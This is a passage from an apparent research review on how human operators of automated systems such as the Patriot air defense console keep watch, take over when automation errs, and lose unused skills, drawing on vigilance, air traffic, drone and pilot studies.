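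That rival idea belongs to a second family of theories, which hold that the task is too monotonous to keep people's attention, so their minds wander. People do report more wandering thoughts as a session goes on, and they sometimes perform better when researchers make the task more varied or add a second one. Hawley and colleagues relied on this kind of theory when they warned that too little work can be more troublesome than too much. It suggests designing a console that gives the operator more to do, whereas the first family of theories suggests giving the operator less.

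Newer theories try to account for both sets of findings. Thomson and colleagues proposed that mental resources stay constant through a watch but that people gradually lose control over where they direct them. According to the opportunity-cost model, people continually weigh the benefit of staying on the task against that of doing or thinking about something else, without necessarily being aware of it. Hemmerich and colleagues also describe a study in which detection declined under low and high mental load but not under intermediate load, although later work has not always reproduced the result.

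The two 2025 reviews agree that no theory explains all the findings. Klein and Feltmate think each theory contains some truth and that several causes often operate at once. They warn that a measured fall in sensitivity can be an artifact, but they reject the conclusion that sensitivity never falls. Hemmerich and colleagues give more weight to recent studies that varied signal strength, which makes it easier to tell lapses of attention from poor discrimination. The first of these studies found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. Later studies using the same approach found firm evidence only for the stricter criterion and the lapses.

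Hemmerich and colleagues also point out that the familiar curve, steep at first and then flatter, describes groups much better than individuals. A commander could use it to estimate how many signals a hundred operators would miss in their second hour, but not to predict when one operator will stop paying attention.

### From the clock to the radar console

A Patriot screen should be easier to monitor than Mackworth's clock because tracks stay on it for many seconds and carry symbols that are easy to read. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals remain visible. Elliott had earlier noted that close simulations of radar and sonar searches never produced the decrement seen in simple laboratory tasks. Performance in these simulations sometimes declined slowly over two hours, but more often it did not decline at all.

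Studies of complex displays had conflicting results on how much people slow down during a long watch. At the University of Illinois, Adams and colleagues had people watch 6 or 36 symbols on a simulated semi-automated radar surveillance display and press a button when a particular symbol appeared. They rarely missed it, and their average response slowed by only about a second over three hours. Adams and colleagues concluded that a decline of this size would not matter in most working systems. Howell, Johnston and Goldstein had people watch for symbols appearing on or vanishing from a grid. With 32 symbols and infrequent changes, the average response slowed from 8 to 22 seconds over 100 minutes, and the longest responses rose from 24 to 46 seconds.

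In *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance*, US aviation researchers Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone (1977) tested vigilance with a display modeled on the automated air traffic control of the future. They expected controllers to monitor the system and step in only when something went wrong that the computer could not detect. In the experiment, 48 male students watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. Each aircraft had a data block showing its identity, altitude and speed. Ten times every half hour, one aircraft's altitude changed to 999, which the students had been told was a malfunction that the computer had missed. They were to press a button at once and then point out the aircraft with a light pen. If they did nothing, the 999 disappeared after a minute.

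The students missed only one of about 1,900 signals, so by Mackworth's measure there was no vigilance decrement. But they responded more slowly when there were more aircraft, taking an average of 2.5 seconds with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the students with 16 aircraft slowed down significantly during the session, because their slowest responses became slower while their fastest hardly changed. Thackray and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of lapses in attention. Recordings from electrodes around the students' eyes also showed some lapses, and suggested that 12 of the 48 students had at least partly closed their eyes for a second or more while a signal was on the screen. At the end, the students on average rated themselves only slightly bored and reasonably attentive.

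Lapses on this kind of display therefore lead to late responses instead of missed signals. Late responses are a mild problem in air traffic control if the aircraft are minutes apart, but in air defense, a response after the decision window has closed is no more useful than a missed signal. The one-second slowing that Adams and colleagues found would be tolerable in a 30-second window. The longest responses in the study by Howell and colleagues would take up most of that window at the start of a session and exceed it by the end, even though participants only had to notice that a symbol had changed.

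The number of objects on the screen does not fully explain why these studies disagree, because Adams and colleagues found little slowing even with 36 symbols. The rate of events may be part of the explanation. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when non-signals come faster, people detect fewer signals, take longer to detect them, and usually show a larger vigilance decrement, even when signals make up the same proportion of events. This casts some doubt on the idea that a barrage prevents vigilance problems by keeping a crew busy. Picking out one friendly jet from a rapid stream of missiles combines a rare signal with a fast event rate, the conditions under which watchers do worst.

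Real operators also do several things at once, but most vigilance experiments give people only one task. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 participants across two experiments pick out targets while doing a tracking task based on driving. Performance declined at different times on different measures, and the pattern depended on how quickly the targets came. Rann and Almor think that overload, underload and opportunity cost all contributed. Their sessions lasted about 12 minutes, so the results are limited evidence about performance on a watch of several hours.

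The US Army had studied the problem at its air defense center long before it fielded Patriot. *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables* (Bergum and Lehr, 1963) reports 14 experiments at Fort Bliss with about 600 new National Guard trainees who had never operated an air defense console. Their task resembled the Clock Test. They sat in soundproof booths watching a ring of 20 red lamps light up in turn, and pressed a button whenever a lamp failed to light. The results therefore apply to air defense only as far as Mackworth's do, but the researchers chose to test conditions that an air defense unit could change.

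People who worked alone for 90 minutes detected fewer signals after the first half hour. Those who rested for 10 minutes after each half hour kept their detection rate almost constant, whether the signals came 24 or 6 times an hour. Pairs who could tell each other about signals also kept detecting them at a high rate for the full 90 minutes. Some of that advantage came from Bergum and Lehr scoring each pair jointly, since two people who each independently catch 70% of signals will together catch 91%. Pairs who could talk about anything except the signals did not do significantly better than people working alone. Supervision by an officer or sergeant was the other condition that helped most. Bergum and Lehr concluded that motivation explained their results better than learning did, at least for such simple tasks.

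Patriot operators watch together and can discuss what they see, so most experiments, which test people watching alone, probably underestimate how well they perform. But at Fort Bliss, having a partner did not always help. When partners watched independently, their scores tended to be similar, with a correlation of 0.71 at the higher signal rate and 0.77 at the lower one. Bergum and Lehr inferred that the benefit may depend on who the partner is. At a real console, two people can also make the same mistake if both rely on a symbol that marks a friendly jet as hostile.

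### Alarms and wrong classifications

Critics of vigilance research have often objected that its signals are nothing like those on a working console. Laboratory signals are usually faint, brief and meaningless, whereas engineers design alarms so that nobody can overlook them. The research supports part of this objection, since people detect stronger and longer signals more reliably. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that the vigilance decrement arises largely because experimenters make people watch things they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues mention one study that fits his argument, in which people looking for signs of cancer in mammograms did not become less sensitive over time. They reply that other researchers have found declines among drivers overseeing automated cars and in military surveillance. The history of vigilance research also counts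 against Hancock, because the aircrews whose lapses led to Mackworth's research cared a great deal about finding submarines.

The objection holds for anything an alarm can detect, including the missiles that Patriot's computer finds for its crew. But Parasuraman observed in 1986 that the problems of vigilance return when an automated detector malfunctions or something unusual happens. The crew then has to notice that an alarm is wrong, or that the computer has misclassified a track whose symbol looks normal. An alarm can make this harder by drawing everyone's attention to the supposed threat.

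Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how hard this is. If the signal is a wrong classification and the computer gets 10 out of 10,000 tracks wrong, a lieutenant as good as the watcher at the start of the earlier example, with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, would catch nine of the ten errors but would also question about 500 correct classifications. Few commanders would put up with that, particularly during an attack. To question only about ten correct classifications, the lieutenant would need a much stricter criterion (c = 1.63) and would catch only about four of the ten errors. These numbers are invented, and the lieutenant in them never gets tired or distracted, but still misses more than half of the errors because errors are so rare.

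Better information, such as a flight schedule or a radio call, would improve the result by raising d′. Breaks and supervision can only help the crew make full use of the information they have.

It is harder to say how well the measured decrements carry over to this task. In nearly all the experiments, the researchers told people exactly what to look for. Even the supposed malfunction in the study by Thackray and colleagues was always the number 999. People can learn to recognize a fixed pattern with little effort, and the decrement disappeared in one experiment that gave them several hundred practice trials. A misclassified aircraft has no fixed appearance, so the laboratory results probably overstate how well a crew would do.

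Detection generally gets worse as signals become rarer. The slowest signal rate at Fort Bliss was six an hour, while a Patriot operator might never see a real misclassification in an entire deployment, and no one can safely extrapolate from six an hour to one every few years. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had practiced with frequent signals later detected more than others did, even after the signals became rare. A crew that often meets misclassified aircraft in its simulator might likewise remain readier to question the computer on a real watch, although the people in those experiments did not have to wait months for the next signal.

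## Simulator evidence on taking over when automation fails

To take over, an operator has to notice that something is wrong and then act, often on a task that the machine was doing until that moment. Return-to-manual performance is how well and how fast people do a task themselves after its automation fails. Real failures are too rare and dangerous to wait for, so researchers study it in simulators, mostly with students.

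### The standard experiment

People learn a task, then do it with automation that is usually right. At some point the automation misses something, gives a wrong answer or stops working. Researchers record whether people notice, how long they take to respond and whether the response is correct. Some also measure situation awareness, for instance by pausing the simulation, blanking the screens and asking what was on them. A comparison group does the same task by hand or with less automation.

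To compare degrees of automation, researchers usually divide a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation rises as the machine takes over later stages or does more within a stage. Patriot's automatic mode covers all four stages, while its semi-automatic mode leaves the decision to fire to an officer.

In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues ran an influential early experiment of this kind, which Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) describe in their review, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. In a flight simulator, non-pilots tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored the aircraft's systems for faults. They detected over 70% of the faults when they monitored the systems by hand, but far fewer when automation did the monitoring and they had to catch its failures while still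 tracking and managing fuel themselves. The decline disappeared when supervising the automation was their only task.

People in this experiment seem to have shifted their attention to the tasks that weren't automated, which is sensible as long as the automation is correct. Gouraud and colleagues also cite studies in which operators looked at the raw information less often once automation was interpreting it for them. A Patriot crew dealing with radio traffic and launcher faults is closer to the three-task condition than to the single-task one.

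### Air traffic control with more and less automation

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 204 students at the University of Western Australia. The students controlled a simulated sector of airspace that usually held about eight aircraft. They had to find conflicts, which were pairs of aircraft that would pass too close to each other, and move one of the two to another altitude. They also accepted aircraft entering the sector and handed over those leaving it.

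After 25 minutes of instruction and 30 minutes of manual practice, each student did three half-hour sessions with one of two kinds of automation. The less automated version highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, but the student still had to judge which pairs would come too close and then act. The more automated version resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. Both versions missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve without help.

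Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it missed. This is a moderate effect (d = 0.46). If response times followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen student with more automation would be slower than one with less about 63% of the time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved. The students with less automation made more false alarms (d = 0.63), intervening between aircraft that would have passed safely.

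The delay apparently did little harm in this task, since the slower group caught about as many conflicts. Twelve seconds would be 40% of a 30-second decision window in air defense, but the figure does not transfer directly to a Patriot crew because it includes time spent searching a map of crossing flight paths and clicking on two aircraft. The transferable finding is that people who had been judging pairs of aircraft throughout the session were quicker to judge one more. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so it is unclear whether the slower students had lost track of the traffic or were out of practice.

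Every three minutes, the researchers paused the simulation and asked the students to rate their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement on a ten-point scale. For each point a student's workload rating rose above their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. This counts somewhat against the idea that automation harms people mainly by leaving them too little to do, and it suggests that a crew would also be worse at catching the computer's errors during a barrage.

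Students were more likely to catch a conflict that the automation had missed when their trust in it had risen above their own average. But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, rising trust had made people slower to respond. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that students' trust may have risen because they had learned to predict the automation's errors. The failure to repeat the earlier result is a reason not to rely on operators' ratings of their own state to predict who will miss the next error.

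### The trade-off across studies

Researchers have a name for the pattern in which more automation helps until it fails. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base their defense of it on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that members of the group had published in 2014. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

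Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. For each experiment, it ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by how well people did, counting only statistically significant differences. It measured how closely the two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). The average for routine performance was +0.51, so people generally did better with more automation while it worked. But return-to-manual performance, which nine experiments measured, tended to fall with more automation (−0.34), as did situation awareness (−0.29). Perceived workload also tended to fall (−0.24), but the results were mixed, and two experiments found that more automation made people feel busier.

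These figures measure how consistently the experiments found effects in the same direction, but they don't include the size of those effects in seconds or errors. They are therefore not enough to judge whether a gain in routine work is worth the loss when automation fails.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared automation that only helps people understand a situation with automation that recommends or takes action. Their average for return-to-manual performance was −0.90. Wickens and colleagues concluded that designers who worry about failures should keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. This is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and members of the same group ran both.

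Even in semi-automatic mode, Patriot gives operators more help than the less automated group got from Griffiths and colleagues' system. Patriot's computer has already marked the track as hostile and ranked it as a threat, while the students had to judge whether a highlighted pair was a problem. Putting a battery in semi-automatic mode would therefore probably recover only some of the benefit those students had.

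The meta-analysis also defined return-to-manual performance narrowly, as how well people did when the automation broke down completely and they had to do the whole task themselves. Mistakes from following wrong advice counted toward situation awareness instead. The lieutenant whose computer has classified a friendly jet as a cruise missile faces wrong advice rather than a complete breakdown, since the computer is still running and giving an answer.

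### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the evidence came overwhelmingly from students doing tasks they had learned in a few hours. Only 4 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis tested anyone else. Two tested military personnel, one on a task outside their specialty and the other on a futuristic task. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots on tasks close to their own jobs.

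The meta-analysis's only return-to-manual result from professionals came from the controllers, and it showed no effect of the degree of automation. The pilots performed worse when their automated aid failed, but the return-to-manual average excluded that result. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may hold for simple work. They doubt that it predicts anything useful about complex work, where operators have years of training and the automation has many parts that can each be on or off.

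*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a test of the lumberjack effect in a simulator of a complete nuclear power control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with a computerized system, in four conditions ranging from manual to highly automated. During the work, a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at handling the fault, nor did it reduce their workload. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect.

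Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, for five reasons:

- The valve failed, but the system that guided the crew through the procedure did not. An aid that keeps working might well help people deal with a fault elsewhere.
- The situation awareness measure asked operators which readings were important. It did not ask what the readings were.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop when they had more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
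- Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the gain in normal work with the loss after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, answered each point and kept their skeptical conclusion. They returned to the first point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which used three aviation safety events to argue that researchers had been defining automation failure too narrowly. Automation often goes wrong while working as its designers intended, for instance because a sensor gives it bad data or because it meets conditions it was not built for. The journal published 15 commentaries, and in their rejoinder Skraaning and Jamieson noted that none of them argued that the failures researchers usually stage are realistic. One commentary reviewed experiments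 on automated driving and found only two in which the failure arose from how the parts of the wider system fitted together.

This broader definition is clearly better for weapons, because a computer that misclassifies a jet with a broken transponder as a cruise missile has no fault that a technician could find. But even under the broader definition, the nuclear experiment is not a good guide to that case. Patriot's computer would itself be the source of the error, and the crew would have to act against its answer, whereas the nuclear crews, by Wickens and colleagues' account, still had an aid that helped them.

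The objection about situation awareness is also strong. A lieutenant can know that altitude matters for telling a jet from a missile without knowing the altitude of the track on the screen. When Endsley renewed this criticism in 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson replied that nobody has sufficiently validated any measure of situation awareness for process control. That fairly answers the charge of using an unvalidated measure, but it does not show that their measure captured what an operator needs during a takeover.

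The small number of crews matters most for interpreting the lack of an effect. Griffiths and colleagues needed large groups to see a difference of 0.46 standard deviations clearly. An experiment with two separate groups would need about 75 crews in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Jamieson and Skraaning had every crew work in every condition, which is more efficient, but an experiment with eight crews could still easily miss such an effect. Their results count against a trade-off large enough to show up in any professional setting. There could still be a moderate trade-off, and the delay it causes could be enough to use up the time available for a decision.

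Other experiments with professionals suggest that expertise does not protect people completely. Gouraud and colleagues describe one in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts. In another, pilots flying simulated approaches thought about unrelated matters more often when the level of automation was higher and they did not have to interact with it, although they could have used the spare time to plan ahead. Neither experiment tested how well people took over after a failure, so both support the mechanism more than the trade-off.

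An experiment that could decide between the two sides would put professional crews in a realistic simulator and randomly assign them to different degrees of automation. The automation that had been helping them would then make one mistake without warning. The researchers would measure the crews' routine performance before the mistake, their knowledge of current readings, and how long they took to correct the mistake. If crews with more automation did better in routine work but corrected the mistake later or less often, the lumberjack effect would hold for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning would be right if those crews corrected it just as well. Showing that would require enough crews to rule out any delay that would matter on the job, which another nonsignificant difference among a handful of crews could not do. Air defense would be a good setting because Patriot consoles already have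 a built-in trainer that could present a misclassified jet.

### Finding targets with automated help

Unlike the air traffic studies, experiments on military tasks address whether a person should approve the machine's decisions or only be able to reverse them. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, had people supervise four simulated drones searching for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The drones flew themselves and photographed what they found. Someone then had to label each find as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end of the mission the participant chose a route with no enemies on it.

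Each participant flew one five-minute mission in each of four conditions. In the manual condition, the person chose every label. In the advice condition, the drone suggested one. In the consent condition, the drone selected a label and the person had to confirm or change it. In the veto condition, the drone applied the label by itself and the person could change it afterward. The drones missed two targets in every mission, and in every condition except the manual one they also mislabeled two. The researchers had told participants to expect the drones to be right about 90% of the time.

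| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Among the 41 people whose results Rebensky and colleagues analyzed, accuracy was significantly lower, and workload and distress significantly higher, under manual control than under consent or veto. Advice did no better than manual control, perhaps because people still had to inspect every picture and enter the label. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. The overall scores therefore do not support the view that more human involvement makes identification more accurate.

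However, as the drones did more, people left a larger share of the drones' mislabeled targets uncorrected, and this share was highest under veto. People under veto also found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed, fewer even than people working manually. Automation bias would produce this pattern. Overall accuracy under veto was high mostly because the drones were usually right, and this concealed that the supervisors were contributing less. Consent reduced workload almost as much as veto did, and people using it corrected more of the drones' errors.

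Participants' route choices did not match their accuracy scores. They chose wrong routes most often in the manual condition and never in the advice condition. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a more accurate map of targets does not guarantee a better decision by the person reading it.

Consent is reasonably similar to Patriot's semi-automatic mode, because in both cases the machine proposes an answer and nothing happens until a person accepts it. Veto is a poor match for Patriot's automatic mode, because participants could correct a drone's label at any time before the mission ended and no one came to harm in the meantime, while a Patriot operator can object only during the decision window. Since participants corrected the fewest errors under veto even with time to spare, they would probably correct even fewer under a strict deadline.

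The advantage over manual control may also be smaller than it looks. Participants working by hand had five minutes per mission to open, inspect and label some two dozen targets while watching four video feeds. Some of their lost accuracy may have come from running out of time, as one participant suggested by complaining that categorizing was time-consuming. The result is therefore more relevant to a barrage than to a single doubtful track when little else is happening.

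*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment closer to the moment of firing. It compared manual control of a simulated aircraft with full automation and with partial automation, in which the computer found and identified the target but the pilot controlled weapon release. Manual control produced more tracking error than either automated condition. On a monitoring task, people responded faster when they controlled the release than when the computer did everything. Apart from any legal or moral reasons, then, the experiment supports leaving the final decision to the pilot because it improves performance.

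But a faster response on a monitoring task does not show that the pilot made a better decision about the target. If the computer had misidentified the target, keeping control of the trigger would help only a pilot who could check the identification. Participants in Rebensky and colleagues' experiment could enlarge the photograph to see whether the soldier was an enemy, whereas an air defense operator has no photograph to check.

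### From students to crews

Most participants in these experiments were novices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has spent several years testing when novices can stand in for experts. It ran three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports that the method placed comparable mental demands on both groups, and concludes that students can help identify safety problems caused by workload. The paper leaves automation to later research, so it only partly supports applying the student results to professional crews, who may find a task as demanding as students do but differ in how quickly they recognize that a computer is wrong.

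Experts may do better because they can learn when to distrust the machine. In a comment that Skraaning and Jamieson quote, Shayne Loft, a member of Griffiths and colleagues' team, criticized most experiments in his field for making the automation fail at random, so that participants can learn only how often it fails. In the aviation and defense settings he had observed, reliability depended on circumstances, and operators learned when to intervene. Students had no such knowledge, so in this respect the experiments probably make crews look worse than they are. However, operators must see the computer make errors to gain this advantage, and air defense crews seldom do outside training.

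The error rates probably bias the results the other way. Griffiths and colleagues' automation missed one conflict in five, and Rebensky and colleagues' drones mislabeled one target in twelve. Participants encountered several errors within an hour or two, and in the drone study they knew roughly how many to expect. People often miss a reliable system's first failure, then get better at catching later ones. A crew on a real watch has to catch the first failure, possibly after months without any, so averages over repeated failures are probably too favorable.

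The sessions were also short. The air traffic students worked with automation for an hour and a half in all, with breaks, after practicing the manual task the same day. Their responses therefore slowed without the fatigue of a long watch or the loss of skill from months without practice. For crews, those problems would add to the delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured.

The effect of danger is harder to predict. The air traffic students could earn a bonus of 5 to 20 Australian dollars, and no lives depended on their performance. A crew under attack has a much stronger reason to concentrate, but also a strong reason not to overrule a computer that warns of an incoming missile. A student who intervened unnecessarily in the simulation heard an alert and carried on, but a lieutenant who wrongly holds fire may be killed, and so may want far more evidence than any student did before overruling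 the computer.

The most common kind of simulated failure also differs from the kind that kills friendly pilots. In Griffiths and colleagues' study, the automation failed to act, and the student had to supply the missing action. When a battery in automatic mode misclassifies a friendly jet, the operator has to stop a launch. That takes less skill than rerouting two aircraft, so the student results may exaggerate how long the action itself would take, and they give little idea of how long an operator would take to decide it was necessary. The mislabeled drone targets are a closer match, because the machine had also given a confident wrong answer, and people overlooked more of those answers when it no longer needed their approval.

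## Evidence on how unused skills fade

Most people in the simulator experiments had learned their task only hours before the automation failed, whereas a Patriot operator may have learned the job months or years earlier and left most of it to the computer since. Critics of automation call the result "deskilling", a word that covers three different problems.

A lieutenant who could once sort a screen full of tracks by hand but no longer does it well has experienced skill decay. Another lieutenant never learned to sort them because the computer already did it when he or she joined. A third can still call up a track's altitude and hold fire within seconds, but has become poor at judging which tracks call for those actions.

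To show that a skill has decayed, researchers have to measure the same operators before and after a period without practice, whereas showing that operators never acquired it requires comparing them with others who learned to do the task by hand. Either test also has to measure judgment, because timing keystrokes alone would not detect its loss.

### Months without practice

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Arthur, Bennett and colleagues combined studies that tested people at the end of training and again after a period without practice. After dropping 11 outliers, they had 178 results covering 8,719 people. They expressed each loss as d, the change in average score from the first test to the second, divided by the standard deviation. If scores follow a normal curve, a d of −1 means that about 84% of newly trained people would outscore the average person tested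 after the gap.

| Time without practice | Results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Longer gaps went with larger losses overall, but these figures do not form a forgetting curve. People presumably don't recover a skill between the second week and the third month. Each row comes from different studies of different tasks, and half of all the results fall in the first week. In their abstract, Arthur and colleagues give the loss after a year as a d of −1.4, which would put the average person below about 92% of people fresh from training. They also describe this loss as performing at less than 92% of the earlier level, but the 92% is a percentile, not the share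 of skill that people kept.

Later reviews found slower losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* combined 111 results and found an average of only −0.38, again with no clear linear relationship to time. The largest review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports and treated time as continuous rather than sorting it into bands. It estimated that people who stop practicing lose half of what training added to their accuracy in about six and a half months, and half of what it added to their speed in about 13 months. These are probably the best general figures available to a commander wondering how long a crew can go without practice. However, they cover procedures with a physical component, and judging a doubtful track involves almost no physical skill.

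How much skill fades depends considerably on the type of task. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of −0.75 on physical tasks and −1.15 on cognitive ones, which involve perception, problem solving and decisions. The loss was −1.00 on tests of accuracy but only −0.32 on tests of speed. A missile crew returning after a long gap might therefore act almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes.

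These comparisons pool all the time intervals, and the task features overlap. Based on earlier reviews, Arthur and colleagues had expected fixed sequences, such as preflight checks, to fade faster than continuous tasks, such as tracking and problem solving. They found the opposite, and suspected this was because most of the cognitive results in their collection happened to involve continuous tasks. Similar overlaps could have distorted the other comparisons. An earlier review of spaceflight skills found that, on motor tasks, people lost speed sooner than accuracy.

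The setting of the test seemed to matter even more. The average loss was −0.94 when people took the later test in the same place and way as the first, and −2.07 when either had changed, although the second figure comes from only four results. Patriot crews can practice on the console they would use in combat, which should help, but a drill does not reproduce the noise and fear of an attack.

Arthur and colleagues excluded studies in which people practiced during the gap, and 88% of their results came from laboratories. Air defense crews hold drills, so the skills they drill should fade more slowly than these averages suggest. Crews would retain the button sequences that Hawley and colleagues saw them rehearsing, but could lose skill at making decisions that nobody rehearsed.

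### Pilots who could still fly by hand

Airline pilots are the best-studied example of people who work while a machine does much of their job. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognizing abnormal situations. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, asked whether years of automated flying had a similar effect on pilots who had never stopped working.

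Researchers put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. All 16 said they had practiced hand-flying considerably in their early training. Only two still practiced, at least sometimes, with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls) turned off. The pilots still flew fairly well. They seldom strayed from the landing path, and the few who did noticed quickly and broke off the approach. They had more trouble during the busy climb after an abandoned landing. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots.

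The pilots did much worse at navigation, for which they had to use radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft along a programmed route. None of them ever practiced this. All but one still remembered how to tune the equipment correctly. But seven of the 16 were off by two miles or more when locating the point at which a pilot who cannot land must give up the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four failed to begin a descent that they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot made no navigation errors.

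Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the system that announces instrument failures and caused three failures. With one exception, every pilot remarked each time that something was wrong. They had more trouble identifying the fault and avoiding being misled by it. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it off their assigned altitude, although another altimeter in the cockpit was working. Only nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots slowed until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

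Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session also did worse. The share of thoughts unrelated to the flight correlated at 0.56 with navigation errors and at 0.76 with the number of stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow what the automation is doing keep their cognitive skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. This explanation is plausible, but 16 pilots is a small sample for a correlation, and some may always have been less attentive and would have made the same errors 20 years earlier.

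The main result has the same limitation, because nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks before their automated careers and there was no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by hand. The experiment therefore shows which skills were weak, but not whether they had faded. Only the 1971 experiment, which tested people before and after, directly shows that cognitive skill fades first. Arthur and colleagues' averages are consistent with that finding.

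The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty, as Bainbridge's warning about manual skill would predict, but her second concern, the operator's knowledge of the process, has turned out to be more serious. That makes her argument more relevant to air defense, where operators need little manual skill to veto.

The pilots also had an advantage over the crew of the imagined battery, because their faulty instruments gave readings that conflicted with other instruments or behaved strangely, whereas the misclassified jet's track looks normal.

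### Few studies of missile crews

There is very little public research on how air defense, radar or missile crews lose their skills. No published experiment appears to have trained Patriot operators to a standard, kept them from practicing and then tested them again. An army has reason not to publish such results, because they would show an enemy how ready its crews are.

The closest public evidence on Patriot crews is about why some perform better than others. Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992), in *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, compared soldiers' scores on the military's aptitude test with their results on written tests and in simulated air battles. Soldiers with higher aptitude scores lost less of what they were defending, shot down more hostile aircraft and wasted fewer missiles. Moving up one aptitude category helped at least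 as much as a year of operator experience or frequent training. After aptitude, experience had the most consistent influence. Orvis and colleagues did not test whether skills fade without experience, though skills that grow with it could well do so.

Army researchers have studied retention in other jobs. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues) covers soldiers called back from civilian life, and *Target Acquisition and Analysis Training System (TAATS)* (Heuckeroth, Smith and Shope, 1988) covers target acquisition. The U.S. Army Research Institute's *Retention of Digital Skills* (2011) covers command-post software, which is closer to a Patriot console because the work also consists of reading symbols on a screen. In *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills*, Goodwin reported that many units liked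 the Army's tools for assessing these skills but that researchers had yet to validate them formally.

A retention study on missile crews would face the problems that Holt, a scientist supporting the Air Force Research Laboratory, lists from research on pilots. Some scores were so close to the maximum that a decline was hard to detect, so a finding of "no decay" might only mean that the test was too easy. The pilots were also highly experienced, which slows decay, and they practiced during what was supposed to be a practice-free interval.

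Reports from the field can also confuse decay with a lack of training. *Maintaining Air Superiority*, a U.S. Army article on planning air defense for combat brigades, calls air defense a "perishable combat skill". Its evidence is that units keep arriving at a major exercise center with uncertified teams who have little or no hands-on experience with Stinger, a portable missile that soldiers aim themselves. This shows that the soldiers were never trained properly, not that their skills faded. Automation is not the cause either, since the article attributes the problem to units that treat air defense as an extra duty.

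### Endoscopists without their AI aid

Doctors who look for growths in the bowel now often use software that marks suspicious spots on the video. Because hospitals record what each doctor finds, this is one of the few jobs in which researchers can track deskilling as hospitals introduce automation. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

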